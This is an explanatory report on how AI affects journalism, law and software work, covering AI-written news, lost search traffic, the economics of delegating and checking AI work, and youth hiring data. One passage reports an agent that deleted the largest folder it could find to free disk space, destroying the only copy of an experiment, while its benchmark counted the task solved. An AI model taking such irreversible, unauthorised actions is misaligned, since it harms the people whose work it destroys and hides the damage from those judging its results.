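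*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) analysed 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between June and September 2025, using Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing.

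The result depends on the detector, Pangram, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. The company reports that Pangram wrongly flags about 0.001% of human-written news articles, while an outside test found 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, when almost nobody had access to ChatGPT, and it flagged five (0.1%). At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles flagged in the main study would be false alarms.

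That check used opinion pieces from three national newspapers. Local weather reports are more formulaic, so the detector might mistake them for AI writing more often. Russell and colleagues tried a second detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 articles. It agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles labelled human but only 78.4% of those labelled AI. GPTZero rejected some of Pangram's AI labels but also flagged some articles that Pangram had passed, so extending its results to the whole collection would give an AI share of roughly 8.6%. The overall share looks fairly reliable, even though the detectors disagree about quite a few individual articles.

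AI use varied widely between newspapers. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles in papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% in smaller ones. It flagged 31% of articles in languages other than English, mostly Spanish. Opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal were about six times as likely to contain AI writing as news articles in the same papers. Guest writers, such as politicians and executives, accounted for much of this, while veteran columnists used almost no AI.

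Russell and colleagues read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed the use of AI, so readers could seldom tell that it had been used. Of the newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI. Editors have a reason not to disclose it, since 56% of Americans in a survey the team cites would have less confidence in an article if they knew AI had written it.

The researchers also checked the facts in 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written. They found at least one invented claim, such as a made-up quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41% of the AI articles and 5% of the human ones. AI may not be responsible for the whole gap, because a newspaper with hardly any editors may both use more AI and miss more mistakes, whether AI or people make them. Even then, using the models of 2025 clearly didn't make up for the lack of editors.

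In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version of Pangram labelled 188 of 1,000 US news and opinion articles from 10 and 11 November 2026 as AI. The researchers used those articles to compare detectors, not to estimate how common AI writing is, and the mix of newspapers may be quite different, so the result doesn't show that AI's share of the news has doubled since then.

### Newsrooms that let AI write

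Kahn reports that a database by the Ukrainian journalist Katya Gorchinskaya lists about 30 news outlets that have built their whole operation around AI. The outlets differ mainly in what a person still does before publication.

At RuntimeWire, the software holds a story back if the evidence is thin or if it can't attribute a central fact. Some stories go out automatically under rules Merket has set. Every article carries Merket's name because Merket is responsible for all of them.

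Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, has no human editor. Two agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather the news separately each morning. The system then chooses the stories and writes them according to a published charter. Other AI models check the facts and can block an article, and a final model writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, writes the rules but doesn't see the stories before they are published.

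So a model can decide what to publish, in the sense that a website runs on its decisions every day. But Salmeri doesn't trust it with every subject. The charter bans all crime and court reporting, medical advice and drug dosages, because Salmeri is responsible for any harm. These are sensible precautions for a one-person publisher, but a town whose only news site followed them would have nobody covering its courts. Both founders describe careful checks, but an outside count of their errors would be better evidence that the checks work.

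Older outlets have also given AI much of the writing. One AI-assisted reporter produces most of the business site Quartz, according to *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter writing 50+ stories* (Waugh, 2026). Writing 50 stories in an eight-hour day leaves less than ten minutes for each, enough to read a draft but not to call anyone about it. The cryptocurrency site Decrypt introduced an AI byline, Decrypt Agent, in March 2026 and laid off several writers in July. By 20 October the agent had written 625 articles, about three a day, according to *Crypto news sites using AI to produce content* (Roush, 2026). This is probably the clearest sign so far of AI replacing journalists, though the whole cryptocurrency press was cutting staff at the time.

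Staff at McClatchy's Sacramento Bee learned of the summarising tool only when an editor asked a reporter to review an AI version of the reporter's own story. Reporters across the chain refused to let the company put their names on AI articles, and many of its papers used editors' names instead, with a note about the AI. In 2025, McClatchy's Miami Herald had hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee AI-written material. By July 2026, according to a colleague, that person was reporting on real estate instead.

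Newsrooms have had several years to learn from each other's failures with AI. In early 2023, the technology site CNET corrected 41 of the 77 personal finance articles it had produced with AI. Some of the errors were in basic interest calculations. Later that year, the website Futurism revealed that Sports Illustrated had published product reviews under the names of writers who didn't exist, with AI-generated portraits. The contractor that supplied the reviews said people had written them.

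Fake authors still get published. In 2026, the Mississippi Free Press admitted that it had published an AI-written column by an invented person. Tobitt reports that the editors became suspicious only when the name on the invoice didn't match the byline. Wired had caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before. In both cases, the writing was good enough for the editors to accept, and they hadn't verified the writer's identity.

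Readers also find it hard to tell AI articles from human ones when the subject is formulaic, according to earlier research that Kraishan and colleagues review. This finding is relevant to reports of football results and company earnings, but it is weak evidence about the rest of journalism, because readers can't see what a reporter failed to find out.

A better test would give a reporter and an agent the same tip, the same week to work on it, and permission to contact anyone. Experienced editors would compare the stories without knowing which was which, and somebody else would check the facts. No such study of a current model seems to exist, so for now the claim that AI can match a good reporter rests mostly on its ability to write as well as one.

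### Losing the reader

Journalists can lose their jobs to AI even if no model does their work. News sites earn money from visitors, who see ads and sometimes subscribe. Since 2024, Google has shown AI Overviews, short AI-generated answers, above many of its search results. A reader who is satisfied with the answer doesn't visit the site that paid for the reporting.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 US adults for a month and found that they clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview. People can also skip Google altogether. One in five Britons now uses AI to access news, according to an Ofcom survey described in Ponsford's *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (2026).

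Publishers' traffic from search has fallen sharply. *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in July that visits from Google Search fell 34% in a year, based on figures from the analytics company Chartbeat. Over two years, small publishers lost 60% of their visits from search, medium-sized ones 47% and large ones 22%. In November, the large publisher Ziff Davis reported that its visits from Google's unpaid results had fallen about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

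Traffic can fall for other reasons, such as a quieter year for news or a change in how Google ranks sites. The best evidence that AI Overviews are at least partly responsible comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen with 1,000 users. The summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches that ended without a click by 33%, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). They did not make users more satisfied with the results.

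A University of Washington study, *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), found a much smaller effect on Wikipedia, a loss of about 5% of visits from search (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). According to the study, only some readers of English Wikipedia live in the United States, the data include other search engines, and Google showed summaries for only some searches. The 5% is therefore an average over many visits that the summaries couldn't have affected, which helps explain why the effect looks smaller.

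How much a newspaper loses depends on how much of its audience comes from Google. By one estimate, search supplied 35.5% of The New York Times' traffic, down from 44% three years earlier. If a local site got the same share of its traffic from Google and lost 34% of those visits, its total traffic would fall by about 12%. A site that paid 20 reporters entirely from advertising would lose the money for two or three of them if its income fell by the same proportion. The Times is better protected because millions of subscribers come to it directly.

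Google rejects the publishers' account. Its head of search, Liz Reid, has said that the overall volume of clicks is "relatively stable", and another senior executive, Nick Fox, told the BBC that "the web is thriving". Both sides could be right, because Google's claim covers all websites. Clicks that used to go to newspapers may now go to shops, videos and discussion forums, which would keep Google's total steady while newspapers lost revenue that pays reporters.

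Google has also made some concessions. It displays links to sources more prominently and lets sites keep their content out of its AI answers. About 400 publishers, including CNN and the Financial Times, are in a pilot scheme in which Google licenses their news. Publishers have been less successful in court, where a US judge dismissed an antitrust claim by the media company Penske and rejected a proposed class action by newspapers in Arkansas.

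Opting out of Google's summaries may not help a newspaper much if its competitors stay in. Suppose the local paper spends three months proving that the councillor's brother stood to profit from the closure of the pool, then opts out. Another site can have a model rewrite the story within minutes, without copying a sentence, and let Google summarise that version. Readers would then get the answer without visiting the paper that paid for the reporting.

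## Why can a model complete most tasks and still not replace the worker?

A model can do much of a profession's work without anybody losing a job, and a newspaper can lose reporters to AI even if no model does any reporting. Economists usually analyze this with a task-based framework. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm assigns to workers or to capital (machines and software).

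When capital takes over a task, workers lose the income they earned from it, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the displacement effect. But production may become cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks they haven't automated. New tasks can also appear that only people can do, at least at first, such as checking an AI's legal memo (the reinstatement effect).

New tasks for workers don't always appear as fast as automation takes over old ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of US employment in the three decades before their study to faster automation of workers' tasks (especially in manufacturing), slower creation of new tasks for workers, and slower productivity growth.

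Lecture slides from MIT (2026) describe automation in these models as "first-order bad, second-order okay" for workers, unless the technology is only "so-so". So-so automation is just good enough to take the task away from workers but hardly reduces costs, so it creates little new demand for the remaining work. An AI whose output takes a long time to check could easily be so-so in this sense.

### When delegation pays

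Take a lawyer's research memo. Let *h* be the cost of a person writing it, *a* the cost of an AI attempt, *v* the cost of checking that attempt and *p* the chance that it is good. If a person redoes every failure by hand, the memo costs *h* without AI and *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h* with it. Delegation therefore saves:

*h* − [*a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)*h*] = *ph* − *a* − *v*

With *h* = $400, *a* = $10, *v* = $120 and *p* = 0.8, the saving is $320 − $10 − $120 = $190, nearly half the cost of the memo. The firm would break even with a model that succeeded only 32.5% of the time, so even a model that usually fails can save money. But a perfect model would save only $270, because somebody would still have to check the memo. Halving the price of the AI would save another $5, while halving the cost of checking would save $60.

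The need to review and redo answers explains a large gap between two figures for GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks. OpenAI announced that models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that Patwardhan and colleagues give a much smaller figure in the GDPval paper. Once an expert reviews every answer and redoes the bad ones, GPT-5 makes the work only 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast. Review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every answer were right. Current models probably get closer to that limit than GPT-5 did, but they can't pass it unless reviewing gets faster.

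The formula so far leaves out the cost of mistakes that the checker misses. If delegation raises the rate of undetected errors by one percentage point and each such error costs $50,000, the extra errors add an expected cost of $500 per memo, which turns the $190 saving into a $310 loss.

The calculation must also include human errors. If lawyers working alone miss a serious problem in 3% of memos, and lawyers checking a model's draft miss one in 2%, delegation avoids $500 of expected losses and the total gain is $690. The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles showed that people do make such errors. Lijo suggests reporting the cost of an error at which the decision changes, which in the original example is $190 divided by 0.01, or $19,000. A firm can then decide by comparing that figure with a rough estimate of what its own mistakes cost.

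A worker who saves time by delegating to a model may not bear the consequences of its mistakes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to delegate and how carefully to check. If a mistake harms the employer more than the worker, someone who is bad at spotting errors may rationally check too little, and the employer can end up with worse work than before. Small improvements in a model can also change behaviour abruptly. In the memo example, a firm would delegate nothing to a model with a 32% success rate and everything to one with a 33% success rate.

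A firm that wants to replace the lawyer completely also has to stop checking the model's drafts, and it needs evidence that this is safe. In one of Lijo's examples, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. To be 95% confident that a model's defect rate is below that level, the firm would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no defects. It would probably have to repeat much of this audit whenever it switched to a new model.

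Some customers may accept unchecked work. Suppose a company sells the unchecked memo for $10, and one memo in five is wrong. A customer who would lose $500 from a wrong memo has an expected total cost of $110, far below the lawyer's $400, even if the lawyer never makes a mistake. For a customer who would lose $50,000, the expected loss is $10,000. The two options cost the same when a wrong memo would lose the customer $1,950. AI could therefore take over the cheapest work in a profession even if it is much worse than the profession's members, as the cryptocurrency site Decrypt's AI byline suggests. However, many customers can't tell how much a mistake would cost them until it happens, which weakens this argument.

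### Errors over twenty steps

Long jobs give a model more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 98% of the time and failures are independent, a model will complete every step of a 20-step job about 67% of the time (0.98 to the power of 20), and every step of a 100-step job about 13% of the time.

People also make mistakes in long jobs and still finish them, because they notice when something looks wrong and go back to fix it. Agents can recover from errors too, but one error can also make others more likely, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the multiplication only as a baseline. The true success rate may be well above or below it.

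*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task 30.5% of the time. If the agent in the 20-step example recovered that often, its success rate would rise from 67% to 77%. But in 38.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent never noticed anything was wrong. A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if it followed a wrong one.

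External feedback made a large difference. Software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and failed tests exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer noticed their mistakes more often but stayed stuck without such feedback. An agent doing legal work would usually get even less of it.

Benchmarks can also miss damage done by an agent that completes its task. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find. It finished the job, and the benchmark counted the run as solved, but the folder had contained the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks. An undetected error like this can wipe out the savings from many successful tasks.

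A second model could do the checking. If that cut the cost of checking the memo from $120 to $10 without letting more errors through, delegation would save $300 instead of $190, and no lawyer would have to read the good memos.

Repeated attempts can make AI very reliable on some tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, with enough disks to need over a million moves. They gave each move to a separate agent and repeated the question until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of any other. If a model gets a step right 98% of the time, its errors are independent and there is only one possible wrong answer, requiring a two-vote lead raises its accuracy on that step to 99.96%. The 20-step job would then succeed more than 99% of the time.

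This method depends on counting votes, which requires telling whether two answers are the same. That is easy for moves in a puzzle, but two good memos will never match word for word. Errors in professional work are also often not independent. If a client forgot to mention an earlier contract, every copy of the model will overlook it.

Models do less well at checking long pieces of work. Rahman and colleagues asked six frontier models to find the first mistake in each run, and the best model found it in fewer than a third of the runs. The models also had trouble with the simpler task of judging whether a result was good or bad, which doesn't require finding the first mistake. Some rejected too much good work, and others accepted too many failures.

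A small model that the team trained for the purpose did better. Using it to choose the best of an agent's several attempts raised the success rate on a test of computer use from 81.8% to 90.2%, but on SWE-bench only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

AI reviewers, like human ones, can also check less carefully when told that mistakes are rare. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. Someone therefore still has to measure how often the drafting model makes mistakes.

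Asking a model to check its own reasoning is even less reliable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that this can make answers worse when the model has no outside information to check against. AI review will probably replace human review first where the model has that information, for example from software tests, company filings or a database of court decisions. It will be less useful for deciding whether the client asked the right question.

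### What happens to the tasks that remain

The delegation formula treats each task separately, but a failure in one part of a job can ruin the rest. A well-drafted contract is worth little if the lawyer misunderstood the deal. Economists call this O-ring production, after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to jobs by multiplying the quality of their tasks, so if one task has a quality of zero, the whole job does too.

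In their model, automating some of a worker's tasks improves the others, because the worker can spend the saved time on them. Suppose a worker splits an eight-hour day evenly among four equally important tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. A machine takes over two of the tasks and does them exactly as well as the worker did. The worker can now spend four hours instead of two on each of the others, so both become twice as good, and the value of the day's output quadruples. Even if the machine did its two tasks only half as well as the worker had, total output would be the same as before automation.

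In real jobs, extra time on the remaining tasks rarely helps this much. A lawyer who spends two hours instead of one on the phone with a client won't give advice that is twice as good. But it is plausible that if AI handles the documents, a lawyer who understands what the client needs becomes more valuable and may earn more. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of a job's "exposure" to AI, which add up the risks to individual tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

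The remaining tasks also limit how much more a worker can produce. Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. Writing and debugging made up perhaps a third of the work before coding agents arrived. If agents did that part instantly and nothing else changed, a developer could complete at most 1.5 times as much. This fits evidence from 718 firms, where agents increased the amount of code but the number of finished features didn't rise significantly.

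This protection weakens as the number of remaining tasks falls. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a firm that can automate one task for $10 million. The firm still has to pay the worker if 19 other tasks remain, but it saves the whole salary if this is the last one. A management consultant may therefore be safer than a truck driver, even though AI can already do more of the consultant's tasks.

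A reader of that essay commented that workers with many tasks may become increasingly valuable until firms automate the last few, and then lose their jobs very quickly. The number of tasks also varies within a profession. A junior lawyer who mostly reviews documents, or a reporter who mostly rewrites press releases, has less protection than a colleague who also deals with clients or sources.

### When cheaper work creates more of it

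Even if each lawyer can do more, a firm may not need fewer lawyers. That depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. In the earlier example of ten lawyers, AI takes over 30% of the hours that each piece of work requires. If the firm lowers its prices by 30% as well, the number of lawyers it needs is 10 × 0.7^(1 − *e*), where *e* is the elasticity:

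| Elasticity of demand | Increase in work that clients buy | Lawyers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 43% | 10.0 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 12.0 |

The same technology could make one or two of these lawyers redundant or create work for two more. If the firm kept its prices high and took the savings as profit, clients would have no reason to buy more, and the firm would need only seven lawyers.

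Narayanan gives several examples of demand growing after machines took over part of a job. Cash machines made it cheaper to run a bank branch, so banks opened more branches, which still needed tellers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that radiologists would be nearly extinct within five years, but their number has grown. Translation software came close to human quality almost a decade ago, yet the number of translators has remained fairly stable. And AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, which gives lawyers on both sides more to do.

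These examples are good evidence that job losses don't follow automatically from what a machine can do. But extra demand helps workers only if the extra work still needs them. More bank branches meant more tellers because a cash machine couldn't do everything a teller did. If an agent can handle a whole lawsuit over a small debt, a tenfold increase in such lawsuits may not create any jobs for lawyers.

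Demand for news probably responds less to price than demand for software does, because readers have limited time. If articles become cheaper to produce, the additional ones may mostly go unread.

### Old firms and new ones

Many of these points support Narayanan's view that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end work. He argues that a new technology has to pass through four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with them, and organisations change to take full advantage of them. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has hardly begun, even in software.

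When factory owners first adopted electricity, they replaced their steam engines and left the rest of the factory as it was, with disappointing results. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the assembly line, which took about 40 years. Similarly, even after the next model release, firms will still have to connect models to their existing systems, write down knowledge that only their employees have, and wait for regulators to change rules such as those on who may practise law.

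Reliability is another barrier. Narayanan's team tested models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Most benchmarks give the same score to an agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and an agent that has a 30% chance of failing on any task. A firm can hand those 70% of tasks to the first agent and stop checking them, but somebody has to check everything the second agent does.

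A new law firm or news site has no existing workflow to rearrange, so it can design its work around agents from the first day, as the founder of RuntimeWire did. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows why that could matter. In its model, a firm can let AI perform several steps in a row and have a person check only the final result. Giving one of the middle steps to a person would break the chain and require another check, so the firm may leave that step to AI even if a person would do it better.

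Suppose a job has three steps, each with the same costs and 80% success rate as the task in the memo. If a person checks every step, AI saves $570, or three times $190. If a person checks only the final result, for $120, and redoes all three steps when it is wrong, the chance that all three steps succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and AI saves only $464. At a 95% success rate per step, however, checking only the final result saves $879, while checking every step saves $750. Checking only the final result becomes the better choice at about 88%. A model that improves from 87% to 89% could therefore lead a firm to reorganise the whole job and remove two of its three human checks, even after years of improvements that had changed very little.

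Demirer and colleagues find some signs of this in data on AI use. AI tends to do consecutive steps, and it is more likely to do a given step if it also does the neighbouring ones. But the data don't show that firms have reorganised. The single check at the end also has to catch mistakes from every step, and long agent runs can look correct even when they went wrong early.

Narayanan is probably right that no single release will end work everywhere at once. The estimate of decades is much less certain, because software can spread faster than electric motors, and new firms can take customers from old ones that change slowly. Narayanan makes an exception for a break with the past, such as AI that builds better versions of itself, but even that wouldn't remove the barriers outside the laboratory. By the same argument, a pause in AI progress wouldn't end the disruption, because firms would keep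 learning to use the models they already have.

### Tasks that move to other people

A profession can also lose a task that isn't fully automated. For example, a company's employee might use AI to review a supply agreement that the company would otherwise have paid a lawyer to review.

In *Work at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study, Chin and Richmond (2026) looked for signs of this in a sample of more than 800,000 work-related ChatGPT messages from Americans in eight occupational groups, including law and engineering but not journalism. They used AI to classify each message and compare it with the tasks that the US Department of Labor lists for the sender's occupation.

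Most work messages (61.5%) were about generic work such as writing emails. Another 21.8% were about the sender's own occupation, and 16.8% were about someone else's. Among the non-generic messages, 43.5% were about another occupation's tasks, rising to 56% for legal workers. Quoting the 43.5% without explaining that it excludes generic messages makes the shift sound much larger than it is, since only about one in six of all work messages concerned another occupation's tasks.

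Those boundaries are also rough. A lawyer who calculates the interest on a debt may count as doing finance, although lawyers have long done such calculations. The crossover was more common in small workspaces, at 18.9% of typical users' messages compared with 16.3% in the largest. Small businesses may be using AI for work they have no specialist to do, but the difference is modest and could have other causes.

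People still use AI little or not at all for many of their tasks at work. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*, a Google study found that use of its Gemini models passed a minimum threshold on only 21% of the tasks in the median occupation.

Chin and Richmond didn't observe whether the answers were good, whether anyone used them or whether a specialist checked them. They also couldn't tell what the senders would have done without AI. Some might have paid a specialist, but others would have asked a friend or left the task undone, in which case no specialist lost work.

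## Have employers replaced these workers so far?

Employers have not replaced workers on a scale that shows up in total employment. The clearest change is that employers in several countries now hire fewer young people for jobs in which a language model could do much of the work. Most people who already hold such jobs have kept them. Economists disagree about how much of the drop in hiring is due to AI.

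### The gap among young Americans

The most widely cited figures come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford economists used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that together employ more than 26 million US workers. They followed only firms that were in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because ADP gaining or losing a customer could otherwise look like jobs appearing or vanishing. That left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month.

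The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work a language model could take over. The estimates come from earlier research in which GPT-4 assessed the tasks in the US Department of Labor's catalogue. They don't show whether any firm uses a model for the work.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers they had at the start, the exposed occupations now have 89, which is 19% fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace. This 19% gap is the study's headline result. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the other three groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these jobs disappeared.

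Older workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% in the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Young workers left both exposed jobs and other jobs less often than before, so the gap among them comes from hiring. That gap was 15% in July 2025 and has grown since.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude requests to compare occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude with those where they mostly ask for help. Employment of young workers fell where people mostly handed tasks over. It showed no such pattern where they mostly asked for help, and workers over 40 did slightly better in those occupations. This makes AI a more likely cause of the fall, since few other causes would divide occupations this way.

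Base pay has changed much less than employment, and the small differences aren't specific to young workers. The records leave out bonuses and shares, which make up a large part of pay in well-paid exposed jobs, so they could miss some pay cuts.

ADP's customers are larger than the average US firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of young workers was only about 2 percentage points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and may have been zero. In the ADP data it was 13 points. But in professional, information and financial services, the gaps in the two sources were similar, at 21 and 23 points. Those industries include law firms, software companies and publishers, so the result is probably more reliable for employers of the three professions than for the whole economy.

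### France and Canada

*Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the French central bank in October 2026, found a similar pattern in permanent hires across more than 1,500 occupations. Between November 2022 and March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. That is about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. The difference shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

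Young people also left exposed jobs less often. Departures fell by 23%, which helps explain how hiring can drop sharply while the number of employees barely changes. Suppose a firm has 100 young employees in such jobs and normally loses 20 and hires 20 each year. If hiring falls by 28% and departures by 23%, the firm hires about 14 people and loses about 15. It ends the year with about one fewer employee, but it has hired about six fewer young people than usual. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

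Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Youth hiring had fallen more in jobs with little exposure to AI than in jobs where AI seems most able to replace people.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Payroll records to June 2026 | Administrative records to March 2026 | Labour force survey to August 2026 |
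| Ages | 22–25 | 21–29 | 15–29 |
| Measure | Number employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| More exposed jobs | Down 11% | Down 28% | From 3.2% to 3.0% |
| Less exposed jobs | Up 10% | Down 7.5% | From 4.0% to 3.3% |

The Canadian age group includes teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, also mentions US tariffs and sudden changes in immigration, which may have hurt hiring in less exposed jobs. These factors could hide an effect of AI, but youth hiring can also fall a long way without it.

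The Bank of Canada did find a gap in how often unemployed people find work. According to The Logic, the rate for people in the most exposed occupations was 13.9 percentage points lower than for people in the least exposed ones in 2025, compared with 2.2 points lower in 2015–2019. The Bank of Canada reports that the rates at which people lost or left jobs were nearly the same. Its comparison starts before the pandemic, so some of the change may have happened before ChatGPT existed.

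The Irish government also found that employers had adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, according to Gizmodo. The ECB's *AI and the US Labour Market* reports that AI has had little effect on total US employment so far, but that evidence is growing that it harms junior workers in occupations highly exposed to AI.

### Other reasons to hire fewer people

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the AI explanation of the US payroll data is flawed. One alternative they raise is interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. When borrowing is expensive, firms put off expanding and hire fewer beginners.

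Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether interest rates explain the gap by comparing occupations that are similarly sensitive to them. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths only narrowed from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how rates affect software companies. The timing is stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation, because the gap kept growing after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall.

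Another explanation is that firms hired too many people during the pandemic and have been correcting this since. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to other occupations by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise and were more or less complete by November 2022, so overhiring doesn't explain the other 17.

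Remote work could matter because employers can often hire someone in another country to do a remote job for less. But the gap also appears in exposed jobs that people can't do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring can't be the whole cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that another team, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent link with AI.

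US tax rules also made software development more expensive. Suppose a company earned $1 million and spent all of it on developers' wages. Before 2022, it would have owed no tax on profit. Under a rule that took effect that year, it could deduct only a tenth of those wages in the first year, so it owed tax on $900,000 that it had already spent. In 2025, Congress restored the full deduction for work done in the United States. The employment gap has continued to widen since then, although hiring might take more than a year to recover.

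When Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations from the data, the gap barely changed, and removing technology firms shrank it only slightly. So neither the tax rule nor over-hiring by technology firms can explain the gap in other jobs. Either could still explain much of what has happened to software developers, because this test leaves them out.

Education weakens the AI explanation more than any of these. Exposed jobs tend to require a degree, so anything that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, could look like an effect of AI. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the gap, to about 9 points. Controlling for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to 8 points, which could be due to chance. But models are especially good at what people learn from textbooks, so controlling for education may also remove some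 of AI's real effect. These estimates therefore don't settle how large that effect is.

Economists can rule out more explanations by comparing exposed and less exposed jobs inside the same firm in the same month. This removes the effect of anything that hits the whole firm equally, such as the loss of a big customer. In the ADP data, this method still points to a decline among young workers, but the results vary with the choice of firms and changed noticeably when the team improved its data. The method also can't remove the effect of a tax rule that makes only developers more expensive.

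Researchers can also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. Chen and Stratton did this for coding tools and found no significant change in employment. But successful firms may adopt AI sooner. Euro-area manufacturing and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, according to Banque de France (2026). If these firms would have grown quickly anyway, their growth could hide jobs that AI had replaced.

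The most convincing design would be an experiment in which a large company gave agents to a random half of its teams and recorded how many people each team hired over the next two years. Interest rates, taxes and earlier over-hiring would affect both halves, so they couldn't explain a difference in hiring. But the experiment wouldn't show whether the company had grown by taking customers from competitors that then cut jobs.

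### Developers, lawyers and journalists

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections for each occupation. Those it released in 2025 were far from a forecast of mass replacement:

| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected change by 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers and testers | 1.9 million | +15% |
| Lawyers | 865,000 | +4% |
| Reporters, journalists and news analysts | 49,000 | −4% |

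The Bureau separately counts computer programmers, who mainly write code from other people's designs, and expected their number to fall by 6%. These projections predate the coding agents of 2026, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of what those agents will do.

Of the three professions, software development shows the strongest signs of an effect. INSEE (2026), the French statistics institute, reports that employment in computer programming has declined over the past two years in both France and the United States, while the industry's value added has risen, so weaker demand for software can't be the only cause. Rising productivity could explain the decline, but so could companies realizing they had more developers than they needed.

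Statistics Canada's figures are consistent with both over-hiring and AI as causes of the fall in hiring. Its hiring rate in jobs that involve a lot of coding was above 5% around 2020 and 2021, 2.5% in the six months before ChatGPT and 1.9% in the six months before August 2026. Most of the fall happened before ChatGPT, which is good evidence of over-hiring. Mehdi thinks people often mistake this kind of correction for an effect of AI. But it would be a little surprising if firms were still correcting their 2021 hiring decisions five years later.

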